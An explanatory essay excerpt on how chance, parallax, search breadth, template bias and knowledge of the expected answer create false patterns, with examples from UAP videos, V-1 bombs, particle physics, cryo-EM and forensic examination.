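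It looked much faster because of parallax, the apparent shift of a nearby object against a distant background when the viewer moves. Suppose that the aircraft and the object fly level in the same direction at speeds u and v, and that the object's height is a fraction f of the aircraft's. A viewer who assumes that the object is on the sea will calculate its speed as

(v − fu)/(1 − f)

In the GoFast video, the aircraft was flying at about 190 metres per second, and the object's altitude was 0.53 of the aircraft's. If the object was moving in the same direction as the aircraft at 20 metres per second (45 mph), its apparent speed against the sea was (20 − 0.53 × 190)/0.47, or about −170 metres per second. It therefore seems to move backwards at about 380 mph.

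These figures leave out the wind. The display gave the aircraft's speed through the air, and the air at its altitude was moving at about 52 metres per second. Nobody knows which way the aircraft was heading, so AARO repeated the calculation for every possible wind direction and got a speed for the object of between 32 and 72 metres per second. After allowing for the wind at the object's altitude, AARO estimated that it moved through the air at 2 to 41 metres per second (5 to 92 mph). The object could have been drifting if the aircraft was flying into the wind, but otherwise it needed some speed of its own. AARO's partners estimated that it was a metre across or less, about the size of a bird or small drone, but AARO could not identify it.

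The height is much more certain than the speed. The display rounded the range to a tenth of a nautical mile, so each reading could be wrong by up to 93 metres. An error of that size changes the height by only about 50 metres, but opposite errors in the two readings could change the calculated speed by up to 14 metres per second, which is most of the original estimate. AARO reduced this error by noting the exact frames in which the displayed numbers changed and fitting smooth curves through those points, which gave a speed of 17 metres per second before correcting for wind.

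The camera worked properly, and viewers only have to misjudge the object's distance to see it as fast. AARO reached a similar conclusion about a 2013 video from Puerto Rico, in which one object seems to split in two and enter the sea. AARO's *UAP Case Resolution Reports* describes a reconstruction showing that two objects moved at wind speed and never touched the water. In a 2018 video, an object seems to fly through the plume of Mount Etna. AARO (2024) judged with moderate confidence that it was a balloon about 170 kilometres from the volcano.

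### Six objects at 480 mph

The same illusion probably explains a more recent case. In September 2026 the Pentagon released an infrared video from the Middle East with a mission report of six small spheres that changed direction together at an estimated 480 mph. Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and colleagues (2026), in *Six objects reported at 480 mph in a declassified military infrared video*, used an island in the opening frames to work out the scale. The objects appeared to cross the sea at 665 mph. The aircraft was probably 5.8 kilometres up, where the air is thin and its reported airspeed of 120 knots corresponds to a true speed of about 84 metres per second. At that speed, the formula above gives an apparent speed of 665 mph for a stationary object (v = 0) at 78% of the aircraft's height. The camera was also turning to follow the group, which could make all six seem to change direction at once.

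Haqq-Misra and colleagues concluded that the objects were probably birds. Each of the six objects brightened and dimmed 7.1 to 7.9 times a second, within the range of wingbeats, and they were out of step with one another. To check whether the video system had caused the flicker, they added artificial dots of constant brightness to the video. The dots' brightness varied by at most 1.7%, compared with 12% to 26% for the objects.

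The frequency alone is weak evidence. Wingbeats of 2.5 to 10 per second cover half the range that a camera recording 30 frames per second can measure, so a random flicker would fall there about half the time. Six similar but independent rhythms are more persuasive. The main problem for the theory is that the birds would have been about 4.6 kilometres up, higher than most species fly. The researchers also could not rule out a fast object further away.

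The crew never measured the distance to the objects, so they guessed the objects' speed from the sea behind them. Yet that speed made the case seem extraordinary. The figure may also contain a typing error, because the report has the letter O in place of a zero. Haqq-Misra and colleagues read it as 480 mph, but note that 48 mph would be more typical of a bird.

### Missing metadata

Most of the released videos contain less information than GoFast. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu (2026), in *Limits on Kinematic Inference from the PURSUE Airborne Sensor Videos*, examined 112 videos that the Pentagon released under PURSUE, its programme for publishing files on unidentified anomalous phenomena (UAP). None contained enough information to calculate a speed.

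| Information | GoFast | The 112 videos |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the object | On the display | In none |
| Camera's pointing angles | On the display | Hidden or unavailable in all |
| Camera's field of view | Not needed, given the distance and angles | Recoverable in one |
| Aircraft's speed | On the display | In none |
| Aircraft's heading | Missing | In none |

In the one video with a visible angle scale, an object crosses the picture in about a tenth of a second. If it was 10 metres away, it was about 12 centimetres long and moving at 21 metres per second relative to the aircraft, like a bird. If it was one kilometre away, it was 12 metres long and moving at 2,100 metres per second, several times the speed of sound. The video would look the same in both cases. Speed is even harder to estimate when the camera follows an object, because the object stays near the centre of the frame.

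AARO had to use a compressed public copy of the GoFast video because the original file and its metadata are gone. In other cases the Pentagon blacked out the display before releasing the video, and sometimes the crew never measured the distance. Kopparapu told Hanks (2026, *Scientists Just Analyzed More Than 100 UAP Videos*) that distance is perhaps the most important missing quantity. AARO can use classified data to resolve cases, but outside scientists cannot check its conclusions without the same data. By 20 November 2026 the Pentagon had released eight batches of files, none of which showed that alien craft were visiting Earth (Anderson, 2026, *Pentagon UAP files part 8*).

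Calibration and repeat measurements matter for the same reason. NASA's 2023 panel suggested comparing sightings with images from commercial satellites, which can show objects from under a metre to several metres across if a satellite happens to be overhead. A second sensor in a different place could also show how far away an object is, which a single camera cannot.

According to AARO's *Fiscal Year 2025 Consolidated Annual Report on Unidentified Anomalous Phenomena*, the office received 319 reports in the period ending in May 2025. It resolved 114, all as ordinary things such as balloons, birds, satellites and aircraft, and archived 191 for lack of data. The resolved cases probably had better data than the archived ones, so they don't prove that every archived case is ordinary, but missing data are not evidence of anything extraordinary. Civilian pilots often estimated that lights were at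 45,000 to 60,000 feet. AARO later identified many of these lights as sunlight reflecting off satellites, which orbit more than a hundred miles up.

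## How much pattern does chance produce?

Chance produces clusters, peaks and resemblances to familiar things, and the more places someone searches, the more of these they will find. An observer who finds a striking feature therefore needs to know how often a record with no signal would contain one at least as striking. A short calculation can sometimes give that rate, but it requires knowing how widely the observer searched.

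### Flying bombs on London

In 1944 Germany began attacking London with V-1 flying bombs, which were small pilotless aircraft. Many people believed the hits came in clusters. The actuary R. D. Clarke tested this in *An Application of the Poisson Distribution* (1946). He divided 144 square kilometres of south London into 576 equal squares and counted the hits in each. There were 537 hits, an average of m = 537/576 = 0.93 per square.

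If every bomb is equally likely to land in any square, wherever the others land, the hits per square follow the Poisson distribution. The expected number of squares with k hits is

576 × e^(−m) × mᵏ / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! means 1 × 2 × … × k (with 0! = 1).

| Hits in a square | Squares expected by chance | Squares observed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 226.7 | 229 |
| 1 | 211.4 | 211 |
| 2 | 98.5 | 93 |
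| 3 | 30.6 | 35 |
| 4 | 7.1 | 7 |
| 5 or more | 1.6 | 1 |

Clustering would have produced more squares with no hits or with several than chance predicts, and fewer in between. Clarke compared the observed and expected counts with a chi-squared test, which divides each squared difference by the expected count and adds up the results. If the bombs had fallen at random, the fit would be at least this bad 88% of the time.

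Londoners understandably suspected a pattern, since 229 squares escaped and 136 were hit two or more times, taking 61% of the bombs. If the bombs had fallen as evenly as possible, 537 squares would have had one hit each and 39 would have had none. The mathematician William Feller, who used Clarke's table in a textbook, wrote that "to the untrained eye randomness appears as regularity or tendency to cluster". Random events also seem to cluster in time. If faint flashes arrive at random, averaging one per second, 63% of the gaps between them are shorter than a second, so an observer sees bursts separated by long pauses.

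Clarke's result does not show that the bombs fell evenly across London. He deliberately chose an area where the average density hardly changed, and north London had fewer hits. His test also ignored where the squares were, so it would have given the same answer if all the badly hit squares had been next to one another.

The one square in the last row of Clarke's table must have had seven hits, because the total was 537. The chance that any particular square would have seven or more was about 1 in 18,500, so people living in the square that was hit seven times had some reason to think the Germans were aiming at them. But with 576 squares, the chance that at least one would have seven or more hits was about 3%.

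### The trials factor

The correction from 1 in 18,500 to 3% is an example of the trials factor. Suppose that a chance pattern appears in any one place with probability p. It is absent from that place with probability 1 − p, and from N independent places with probability (1 − p)^N. The probability that it appears in at least one of them is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N

which is close to N × p when the result is small.

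Physicists usually express p as a number of standard deviations, or sigma (σ). A one-sided 3σ fluctuation is a value at least three standard deviations above the average. Under a bell curve, its probability is 0.00135. The table shows the probability of finding at least one fluctuation of a given size when there is no signal.

| Size of fluctuation | One window | 100 windows | 1,000 windows |
|---|---|---|---|
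| 2σ | 2.3% | 90% | Almost 100% |
| 3σ | 0.135% | 13% | 74% |
| 4σ | 0.003% | 0.3% | 3% |
| 5σ | 0.00003% | 0.003% | 0.03% |

A 3σ peak is impressive if someone predicted its position, but a search of 1,000 windows will usually find one by chance. Lyons (2016), in *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses*, distinguishes the local p-value, which is the probability of a fluctuation at least that large where the peak appeared, from the global p-value, which is the probability of one at least as significant anywhere in the relevant range. Neither is the probability that the signal is a fluke, because that also depends on how plausible the signal was beforehand.

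"Anywhere" is hard to define. Lyons writes that a graduate student might count only the places in their own analysis, while the director of a laboratory worries about false claims from any of its experiments. He recommends publishing both the local and global p-values and stating exactly which search the global one covers. Overlapping windows are not independent, so analysts often estimate the global p-value from simulated records that contain no signal.

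Particle physicists usually require 5σ before they claim a discovery, partly because of the trials factor. Lyons also notes that many 3σ and 4σ effects have disappeared with more data, and that researchers may have underestimated an instrument's errors. If those errors dominate and are twice as large as the researchers think, a 4σ effect is only a 2σ effect. He argues that the same threshold does not suit every search, since these risks vary and some claims are much less plausible than others.

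### The 750 GeV excess

In December 2015, physicists at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, reported signs of a possible new particle. A heavy particle that decays into two photons would produce a bump in a graph of photon pairs sorted by combined mass. The collider's two largest experiments, ATLAS and CMS, both found slightly more pairs than expected near 750 GeV, about six times the mass of the Higgs boson. The last column below shows how many independent windows would turn each local p-value into its global p-value.

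| Experiment | Local significance | Global significance | Equivalent number of windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | 3.6σ (1 in 6,300) | 2.0σ (1 in 44) | About 145 |
| CMS | 2.6σ (1 in 210) | 1.2σ (1 in 9) | About 26 |

Neither global result was remarkable, but the two bumps were in nearly the same place. Suppose that ATLAS's search had chosen the mass and CMS had then tested only that mass. The relevant probabilities would be ATLAS's global p-value, 0.023, and CMS's local one, 0.0047. Lyons gives a formula for combining two independent p-values whose product is z:

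z × (1 − ln z)

The product of the p-values is 0.00011, and the combined p-value is about 0.0011, or 1 in 930. If CMS had chosen the mass and ATLAS had tested it, the combined p-value would be about 1 in 4,600. Lyons warns that there is no unique way to combine p-values, and here the two results differ by a factor of five.

Even a 1 in 930 coincidence is less striking across all the searches a laboratory runs. If the experiments made 100 searches like this one, the chance of at least one such coincidence would be about 10%. Theorists nevertheless wrote hundreds of papers about what the particle might be.

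The experiments collected roughly four times as much data in 2016 as in 2015. The significance of a real signal grows with the square root of the amount of data, so a real signal as strong as ATLAS's 2015 excess should have reached about 7σ in the new data alone. In August both experiments reported no significant excess at 750 GeV. Testing the new data did not require a trials factor because the 2015 results had already fixed which mass to check.

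### Choices made after seeing the data

A search can involve extra trials even if the researcher calculates only one result. A researcher may choose a reasonable analysis after looking at the data, but would have chosen another equally reasonable one if the data had looked different. Those other analyses count as trials too. In 2013 the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken called this problem the "garden of forking paths".

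Suppose an observer has a recording in two halves, notices that the second half looks busier, and tests only that half at the 5% level. The observer has done one test and may believe that no correction is necessary. But if the first half had looked busier, the observer would have tested that instead, so the chance of a false alarm is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%.

Small adjustments can have the same effect. Particle physicists select events by applying cuts, which are limits on quantities such as energy. Barlow, in *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics*, describes the temptation to "nudge a cut slightly to include a few more events" after seeing the data. Each adjustment can be easy to justify, but the researcher is likely to stop when the signal looks best.

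People who don't find the pattern they were looking for may notice a different one afterwards and treat that as evidence instead. Grote (2018), in *Intentional Observer Effects on Quantum Randomness*, examined an experiment in which 12,571 people tried to influence a random-number generator with their minds. The main test gave strong evidence against any such influence. The researchers then noticed that slow variations seemed more frequent than in a control set, and suggested that this might be a different kind of mental influence. Grote calculated that chance would produce the pattern about 33% of the time.

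Corrections for the trials factor can be incomplete, as in a study of the Cold Spot. This is an unusually cold patch in the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. In 2007 researchers concluded that the patch was probably the mark of a texture, a hypothetical defect in the structure of the early universe. Their analysis allowed for the fraction of the sky that textures should cover. But Peiris (2014), in *Considerations in the Interpretation of Cosmological Anomalies*, explains that they centred their model on the Cold Spot, although a texture could have been anywhere in the sky, and ignored the fact that textures can also produce hot spots. Later analyses that included these possibilities found no reason to add textures to the standard model of the universe.

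Peiris describes a way to limit how much an anomaly could mean when nobody has an alternative theory to compare it with, which is to build a "just-so" model solely to explain it. The microwave background has surprisingly little correlation between points more than 60 degrees apart, and the standard model gives a value this low only about 0.03% of the time. However, researchers chose the 60-degree limit after seeing the data. Pontzen and Peiris designed a model to fit the anomaly as well as possible, using about 6,900 adjustable quantities compared with eight in the standard kind. The data were only about 150 times (e⁵) as probable under this model as under the standard one. They did not think this gain made such a contrived model worth pursuing, but Peiris accepts that a more speculative scientist might disagree.

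### Searches that nobody recorded

Even a correct formula gives the wrong global p-value if N, the number of places searched, is wrong. An analyst who finds a feature with a local p-value of 1 in 10,000 and reports having searched 100 places will calculate a global p-value of about 1%. If the analyst actually looked at 2,000 places but remembered only the interesting ones, the correct value is about 18%.

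Nobody can calculate the trials factor for the supposed aircraft wing in the lagoon at Nikumaroro, because nobody counted the other shapes Mike Ashmore passed over or the other people who had searched images of the Pacific for Earhart's plane. An expedition to the site could avoid this problem, as the 2016 data did, because it would test a place that had already been chosen.

Researchers can lose track of a search without being dishonest. Shaw and Shaw (2019), in *The flying bomb and the actuary*, repeated Clarke's analysis using 532 hits from wartime damage maps and found that these also fitted the Poisson distribution. They then counted the bombs in 1,000 randomly placed circles across London and published a p-value of 0.02. Months later, when they wrote up their code, the same method gave about 0.15. They no longer had the original code or the seed, the number that determines which random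 circles the computer draws.

They ran the simulation another 100 times, and the p-values ranged from very small to quite large. Shaw and Shaw say they did not pick the 0.02 result for being interesting, and there is no evidence that they did. But a reader of the original article could not have known that another seed would have given a very different result. The method may also have been unreliable with any seed, because the circles could overlap and count the same bomb more than once, while the chi-squared test assumes independent counts.

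### Einstein from noise

Software can also create a pattern by searching many positions and keeping the best match. A well-known example comes from cryo-electron microscopy, in which researchers freeze many copies of a molecule in thin ice and take pictures of them with electrons. Too many electrons would damage the molecules, so researchers use few and the pictures are faint. The signal in one picture is often less than a tenth as strong as the noise, according to TU Delft's *Single-Particle Analysis*, an online textbook chapter. Averaging N pictures improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of √N, and researchers typically use between 100,000 and a million pictures.

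The molecules lie at unknown positions and angles, so the software has to line the pictures up before averaging them. It often does this by comparing each picture with a template, which is an image of what the researchers expect to see. The "Einstein from noise" experiment shows what can go wrong:

1. Make a large set of images that contain only random noise, and choose a photograph of Einstein as the template.
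2. Slide each noise image across the template and stop where the two match best.
3. Average the shifted images.

The average looks like Einstein. Without the second step it would fade to a uniform grey.

This is the trials factor again. Suppose that the images have 100 × 100 pixels, so that there are 10,000 possible shifts, and that the match between noise and template at each shift is a random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The largest of 10,000 such numbers is about 3.9 on average. Every shifted image therefore contains a weak trace of the template, and these traces add up while the rest of the noise cancels. Measured by total squared brightness, the trace in the average contributes about 3.9² = 15, however many images there are, and the remaining noise contributes 10,000/M for M images. The template's share of the average is then

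15 / (15 + 10,000/M)

or about 13% for 100 images, 51% for 700 and 94% for 10,000. The calculation assumes that the template has equal amounts of coarse and fine detail. An ordinary photograph consists mostly of broad patches, so nearby shifts give similar matches and the effect is weaker.

Balanov, Huleihel and Bendory (2024), in *Einstein from Noise*, proved why the average resembles the template. Any image is a sum of waves, and the phases of those waves determine where its edges and outlines fall. As more aligned noise images are averaged, the phases of the average converge on those of the template, with a mean squared error that shrinks in proportion to 1/M, where M is the number of images. The strengths of the waves need not match, so the result usually resembles the template without being an exact copy. The main proof assumes a simple kind of random noise, but they also showed that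 the average remains positively correlated with the template for much more general kinds.

Real molecules also rotate, and a microscope records only a flat projection of them. *Statistical Analysis of the Structure from Noise Phenomenon in Generalized Procrustes Problems* (Yin and Ling, 2026) studies a simplified version of this problem in which each observation is a set of points that the software may rotate to fit a template. When the observations are pure noise, their average after rotation has the same principal directions as the template but may be stretched differently along each one. Adding more observations makes this false structure more stable but doesn't remove it. A weak real signal hardly helps. Under certain conditions, the change it makes to the average grows with the square of its strength, so a signal one tenth as strong changes the average only about a hundredth as much.

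In 2013, researchers published the structure of a protein complex from the surface of HIV, and critics questioned whether their images contained anything but noise. Heymann (2015), in *Validation of 3D EM Reconstructions*, aligned the released images with the published structure and did the same with computer-generated noise. With more than about 100 images, the two sets gave indistinguishable results, and both were consistent with the claimed resolution of about 6 ångströms (0.6 nanometres). The images therefore contained no detectable information about how to align them, and the resolution figure was not evidence that they showed the protein.

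### When the software chooses the images

Bias can enter even earlier, during particle picking, when software scans the microscope's pictures for patches that might contain a molecule. If there are no molecules, a program that keeps only the patches that match a template will keep the noise that happens to look most like the template. The average of those patches then reveals the template, just as reverse correlation did with the noise images that human observers accepted.

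Balanov, Zabatani and Bendory (2025) showed in *Structure from Noise* that selecting data with a template can make averaged noise resemble the template. They used templates of a ribosome, the cell's protein-making machinery, to pick 200,000 patches from 1,000 pictures of pure noise, then sorted and averaged the patches with RELION, a standard program. They gave RELION no template, but the averages still closely resembled the ribosome. The same happened with templates of beta-galactosidase, an enzyme. A higher threshold for a match gives fewer false picks, but each one looks more like the template.

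*Robustness of signal detection in cryo-electron microscopy via a bi-objective-function approach* reports an earlier test with more reassuring results. The test also used a template, this time of the HIV protein, to pick images from noise, and averaging those images reproduced the template. But aligning the images from scratch, starting from random noise or a blurred circle, produced no structure after more than 3,000 rounds. The two studies used different software, which may explain why their results differ. Starting the later steps without a template is still sensible, but it does not reliably remove bias introduced during picking.

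Modern picking programs often use neural networks, which learn from examples instead of comparing images with a fixed template. Balanov and colleagues tested one called Topaz on pure noise. The average of its picks had a faint circle in the centre, while the average of randomly chosen patches was essentially blank. To collect enough picks, the researchers accepted patches to which Topaz assigned at least a 25% probability of containing a particle, instead of the usual 50%. This made false picks more likely, although they say users often lower the threshold for faint data.

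They also tested both methods on simulated pictures that did contain beta-galactosidase. They gave the software either the right molecule or a ribosome, as a template or as training examples, and measured how well the final structure correlated with the true one.

| Picking method | Given the right molecule | Given a ribosome |
|---|---|---|
| Template matching | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Topaz, after further training | 0.24 | 0.08 |

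When given examples of the wrong molecule, both methods produced structures with ribosome-like features, even though the pictures contained none. Topaz did poorly even with the right examples, perhaps because it was further trained on only 20 pictures. These comparisons are therefore better evidence that a network can impose what it has learned than of how often this happens in real laboratories.

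### Comparing two halves of the data

The usual safeguard is to divide the images into two halves, build a structure from each separately and compare them. The real signal should be the same in both, while the noise should differ, as CryoSPARC's *The FSC and Gold Standard Refinement* explains. Researchers measure the correlation between the two structures at each level of detail, called the Fourier shell correlation. They report the resolution as the finest detail at which this correlation stays above a threshold, often 0.143.

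This procedure catches noise that the software fitted separately in each half, but not a bias that both halves share. In the Einstein example, suppose researchers align each half to the same photograph. Each average then contains the same trace of the template plus different leftover noise, so the expected correlation between the halves equals the template's share of the variance in each average. Even though the images contain no signal, this correlation reaches 0.143 with only about 110 images in each half, and 0.94 with 10,000.

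Balanov and colleagues confirmed that picking can make structures built from pure noise agree. They divided pure-noise images into two independent halves, picked 100,000 patches from each and built a structure from each set. The two structures agreed closely when template matching or Topaz picked the patches, and the bias was stronger with template matching. With random picks, the correlation between the structures was close to zero. Independence therefore has to begin before anyone picks or aligns the images. Even then, two laboratories that use the same template could make the same mistake.

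Smooth templates limit the damage because they have no fine detail to impose. Any fine detail in the result must come from elsewhere, although it could still be noise that the software has fitted. Researchers can also leave a known part of the molecule out of the template and see whether it appears anyway, a method called baited reconstruction. *Expectation-maximization for low-SNR multi-reference alignment* (2025), which studies repeated alignment, suggests that dividing the data into small batches may also reduce the bias.

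Chen, McMullan and colleagues (2013), in *High-resolution noise substitution to measure overfitting and validate resolution*, proposed replacing the finest detail in the images with noise and processing them again as another check. Any fine structure that the software still finds must be false. They noted that researchers had been reluctant to use the two main methods of avoiding this kind of error because both give a lower resolution.

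## Does hiding the expected answer from the observer work?

Hiding the expected answer stops observers from steering towards it, and physicists have found practical ways to hide it. This is harder in forensics, where examiners have to look at the record itself and need something to compare it with. In both fields, the evidence that hiding the answer reduces errors is mostly indirect. Langmuir exposed the Davis–Barnes effect by concealing the voltage, but he was testing an existing claim, whereas the methods below aim to stop such claims from arising.

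### Hiding the result

In a blind analysis, physicists finish analysing their data before they see the answer. Roodman's *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* describes an early example from the early 1930s, when F. G. Dunnington measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. His result was proportional to the angle between the electron source and the detector. Dunnington let his machinist choose that angle, somewhere near 340°, and did not measure it accurately until he was ready to publish. An unknown difference of one degree would change the result by about 0.3%, so he could correct his other errors without knowing whether each correction brought him closer to earlier values.

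The physicist Luis Alvarez proposed something similar when a group at Stanford University reported evidence of free quarks. Quarks carry one third or two thirds of an electron's charge, and physicists had found them only bound together inside other particles. The Stanford group reported leftover charges of one third on small metal balls. Alvarez suggested adding a secret random number to each measurement until the group had finished its corrections. The claim ended after that, which fits the idea that the physicists had corrected their data towards thirds but doesn't prove it.

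The KTeV experiment, which studied particles called kaons, built the secret into its software. It measured a quantity written ε′/ε, which describes a tiny difference between matter and antimatter. The program showed the physicists only

hidden value = ±(measured value) + C

where a random-number generator had chosen both the constant C and the plus or minus sign. Suppose, for illustration, that C was 0.0132, the sign was minus and the measured value was 0.0021. The screen would show 0.0111. If a new selection rule raised the measured value by 0.0001, the displayed value would fall by 0.0001. The physicists could see how far each change moved the result, but not in which direction.

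A graph can reveal the answer even if the number is hidden. BABAR, an experiment in California, compared the decay times of B mesons and their antiparticles, and a difference would appear as two curves leaning opposite ways. The BABAR physicists therefore flipped one curve and shifted both by a secret amount. They also looked only at the gaps between the data and the fitted curve, without drawing the curve itself over the data. They later realised that they could plot the sum of both curves, which hid the difference without these steps.

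Scattering experiments need a more elaborate disguise. The Muon Scattering Experiment (MUSE) in Switzerland fires electrons, muons and pions at protons and counts how many scatter at each angle. One aim is to settle a disagreement about the proton's radius. The radius depends on how the counts change with angle, so multiplying every count by a secret constant would hide nothing. Bernauer, Cline and colleagues (2023), in *Blinding for precision scattering experiments*, explain that the software instead withholds each event with probability

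(0.2/3) × (A + 0.3 cos Bθ) × (3 − θ)

where θ is the scattering angle in radians. The secret numbers A and B differ for each kind of particle, charge and beam momentum, and for real and simulated data. With their example values, the software withholds about 9% of real events at 29° and 13% at 57°, but only 4% and 3% of simulated ones. Physicists who divide the real counts by the simulated ones therefore get a result about 5% too low at 29° and 10% too low at 57°, and they don't know the size of either error. The software encrypts the withheld events instead of deleting them, and any two of three key holders can restore them.

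### Hiding the place where a signal would appear

When physicists search for a very rare event, a few detections can decide the result. If they expect no background and find no events, they can say with 90% confidence that the average number of events in such a search is below 2.3. If they find two, the limit is 5.3. Someone who adjusts a selection rule until two unwelcome events disappear more than halves the limit, and someone who wants a discovery can adjust the rule to let more events in.

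Roodman describes a search, published in 1993, for a kaon decaying into a muon and an electron, a decay that standard theory did not predict. The experiment could have detected one such decay in 10¹¹ kaon decays. Any signal would lie in a small box on a graph of the particles' combined mass and sideways momentum, and the physicists did not look inside the box until they had fixed their selection rules and estimated the background. Physicists usually hide a somewhat larger area than they need, so that they can also choose the box's final boundaries without seeing the data near them.

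Hiding the signal region works only if physicists know where the signal would be. A search for a particle of unknown mass, such as the one that produced the 750 GeV excess, has no single region to hide, and Roodman thinks these searches may be the most vulnerable to bias. Physicists can develop the analysis on part of the data and then apply it unchanged to the rest, but a small part may not reveal the problems and a large part leaves little data unseen. If two detectors have to record a signal together, physicists can also pair one detector's reading from one event with the other's reading from a different event, which destroys any real signal but leaves a realistic background to practise on.

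A more serious limit is that perhaps no blind technique works when people identify signals by inspecting events one by one, as they did with most of the records in earlier sections. Roodman and Joshua Klein made this point in a 2005 review, and Golub (2023) quotes it in *Blind analysis in Physics experiments* as part of a case against blinding. A sonar analyst can't adopt KTeV's method of adding a secret constant to the result, because deciding whether a shape is an aeroplane doesn't produce a number.

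### What may change after unblinding

BABAR physicists present an analysis to their colleagues, correct it, and reveal the hidden result only when the reviewers are satisfied. KTeV revealed its first result just one week before announcing it. MUSE plans to reveal its results in stages, starting with the pion data because nobody disputes what they should show. The physicists can then fix any faults that appear there before revealing the remaining results, with the proton's radius last.

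If physicists find a fault in a blind analysis after they know the result, they still correct it. Klein and Roodman saw no reason to publish an analysis known to be wrong just because it was blind. Bernauer and colleagues suggest freezing everything except the necessary correction, but accept that blinding then gives less protection against bias, because the physicists know which way the correction moves the answer.

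Publishing both versions is one way to handle this. A group in Irvine, California, measured the force of gravity while knowing one of its masses only to within 1%, and someone outside the group kept the exact value. The group published its first unblinded result and later improvements separately, which lets readers see how much the improvements mattered. Golub cites this as a case of publishing a wrong analysis just because it was blind, but the account he quotes says only that the group improved the analysis.

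### Is blinding necessary in physics?

The main argument for blinding is that people look harder for mistakes when a result surprises them. The physicist Richard Feynman said this happened after Robert Millikan measured the electron's charge. Later researchers who got a value far above Millikan's looked for a reason it might be wrong, while those who got a closer value "didn't look so hard".

Suppose the true value of a quantity is 10, the accepted value is 8, and a fault is equally likely to raise or lower a new result by 2. If the result is 12, the physicists search for the fault, find it and publish 10. If the result is 8, it matches the accepted value, so they stop searching and publish 8. The average published result is 9, although nobody has cheated. Physicists who couldn't see the result would search equally hard in both cases, and the average would be 10.

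Published measurements sometimes agree suspiciously well. Roodman examined 14 measurements of the ratio of two B-meson lifetimes. Given their stated uncertainties, a chi-squared value of about 13 would be typical, but the actual value was 4.5, and a value that low would occur by chance only 1.5% of the time. Bias towards earlier results could explain this, but so could cautious physicists overstating their uncertainties by a factor of about 1.7. If someone noticed this set of measurements because they agreed so well, the 1.5% figure also understates the probability of chance agreement, because it ignores the other sets that could have stood out (the trials factor).

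Klein and Roodman also found that past measurements of four quantities fitted the previously published average much better than they fitted today's accepted value, with a chi-squared about half as large. Golub replies that the accepted values jumped when accuracy improved greatly, which points to new methods rather than bias. New methods explain the jumps but not the earlier agreement on a wrong value, which could come from bias or from a flaw that all the old experiments shared. Klein and Roodman said they could not show conclusively that bias had influenced the measurements.

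Golub thinks blinding is overkill for a problem that may not exist. He argues that it hinders the search for unknown errors and can delay the discovery of unexpected events in a hidden region. The KTeV physicists did have to remove the secret sign early to evaluate their errors properly, which supports his point about errors. But they kept the secret constant, so they lost only part of the blinding.

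His other example is less convincing. A group looking for a rare decay of the pion concentrated on removing background, because an earlier experiment had suggested that the decay happened less than about once in a million times. Then the group heard that physicists at CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva, had seen it about once in 10,000 times. The signal had been visible in the group's own data from the first day. The account Golub quotes doesn't mention blinding. The group's expectation came from an earlier result, which is the kind of influence blinding is supposed to reduce. Still, hiding the signal region could have caused the same delay.

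Golub ends by recommending that physicists rely on character. But Davis, Barnes and Blondlot do not seem to have been dishonest, so good character was not enough to protect them from error.

### Linear sequential unmasking

Forensic examiners can't avoid looking at the evidence, but laboratories can control what else they see and when. Thompson (2023), in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, gives a test for what examiners need. Let E be the features of two fingerprints, H the hypothesis that the same finger made both, and A the hypothesis that different fingers did. A piece of context, C, is irrelevant to the comparison if

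P(E | H, C) = P(E | H) and P(E | A, C) = P(E | A)

so that it leaves the likelihood ratio unchanged. The curve of the surface that held a print is relevant because it can distort the ridges. A confession is irrelevant, since it doesn't change what the prints would look like if they did or didn't match. Yet more than 40% of requests for fingerprint examination mention the suspect's criminal history, according to Dror (2025), in *Biased and Biasing*.

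A laboratory can appoint a case manager to remove irrelevant information. The suspect's own print is harder to deal with, because the examiner needs it but may start to see its features in the unclear mark. The FBI adopted a more linear procedure partly because of this kind of circular reasoning in the Mayfield case. Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, written with four other researchers, proposed a procedure called linear sequential unmasking:

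1. The examiner studies the mark from the crime scene alone and records its features.
2. The examiner rates their confidence in each judgement.
3. Only then does the examiner see the suspect's print and compare the two.
4. The examiner logs every later change to the original record, and the laboratory limits which changes are allowed.

An earlier version from 2008 allowed unlimited changes as long as examiners documented them. Dror and colleagues objected that documentation makes bias visible but doesn't prevent it. They suggested limits such as capping the share of features an examiner may change, or allowing additions but no deletions. Another option is to let examiners revise tentative judgements freely, but require a second examiner to review any change to a confident one. Dror and colleagues did not want to forbid all changes, because the clear print can reveal a real mistake.

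The second examiner must also not know the expected answer. In April 2024 an Oregon court barred prosecutors from telling jurors that another firearms examiner had verified a result, because that examiner had known the first one's conclusion.

### Choosing the order

In 2021 Itiel Dror and Jeff Kukucka expanded the procedure to cover any expert judgement, including those that don't compare a mark with a suspect. Otgaar, De Beuf and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, list its three criteria for deciding what an expert should see first:

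- **Biasing power:** how strongly the information could influence the way the expert interprets everything else. The least biasing comes first.
- **Objectivity:** how little the information depends on someone's interpretation. A video of an event comes before an eyewitness account.
- **Relevance:** how much the information bears on the question. The most relevant comes first.

To hide the expected answer, a pathologist would examine a body before reading the person's medical history. CSAFE's *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025) presents a tool that helps laboratories apply this procedure to casework.

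The criteria can conflict. Otgaar and colleagues asked 52 legal psychologists how they would assess a child's statement in a fictional abuse case. About 31% would watch the recorded interview first, then read the transcript and finally the suspect's statement, the order Otgaar and colleagues think the criteria imply. About 37% would read the transcript before watching the recording. Some pointed out that the child's visible emotions could bias them, so the recording might be both the most objective item and the most biasing. It also remains unclear how to apply the method at crime scenes, according to *Decision-making at the crime scene*, a review of research on investigators.

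### Could context make examiners more accurate?

Some forensic researchers argue that irrelevant context can help. If a suspect has confessed, the prints probably match, so an examiner who leans towards a match will be right more often. Thompson modelled how this leaning affects verdicts. He fitted bell curves to fingerprint examiners' results, with the threshold for declaring a match measured in standard deviations above the average for non-matching prints. At the examiners' actual threshold of 2.97, declaring a match had a likelihood ratio of about 500. Lowering the threshold to 2.75 halved the ratio to about 250, and lowering it to 2.0 reduced the ratio to 39.

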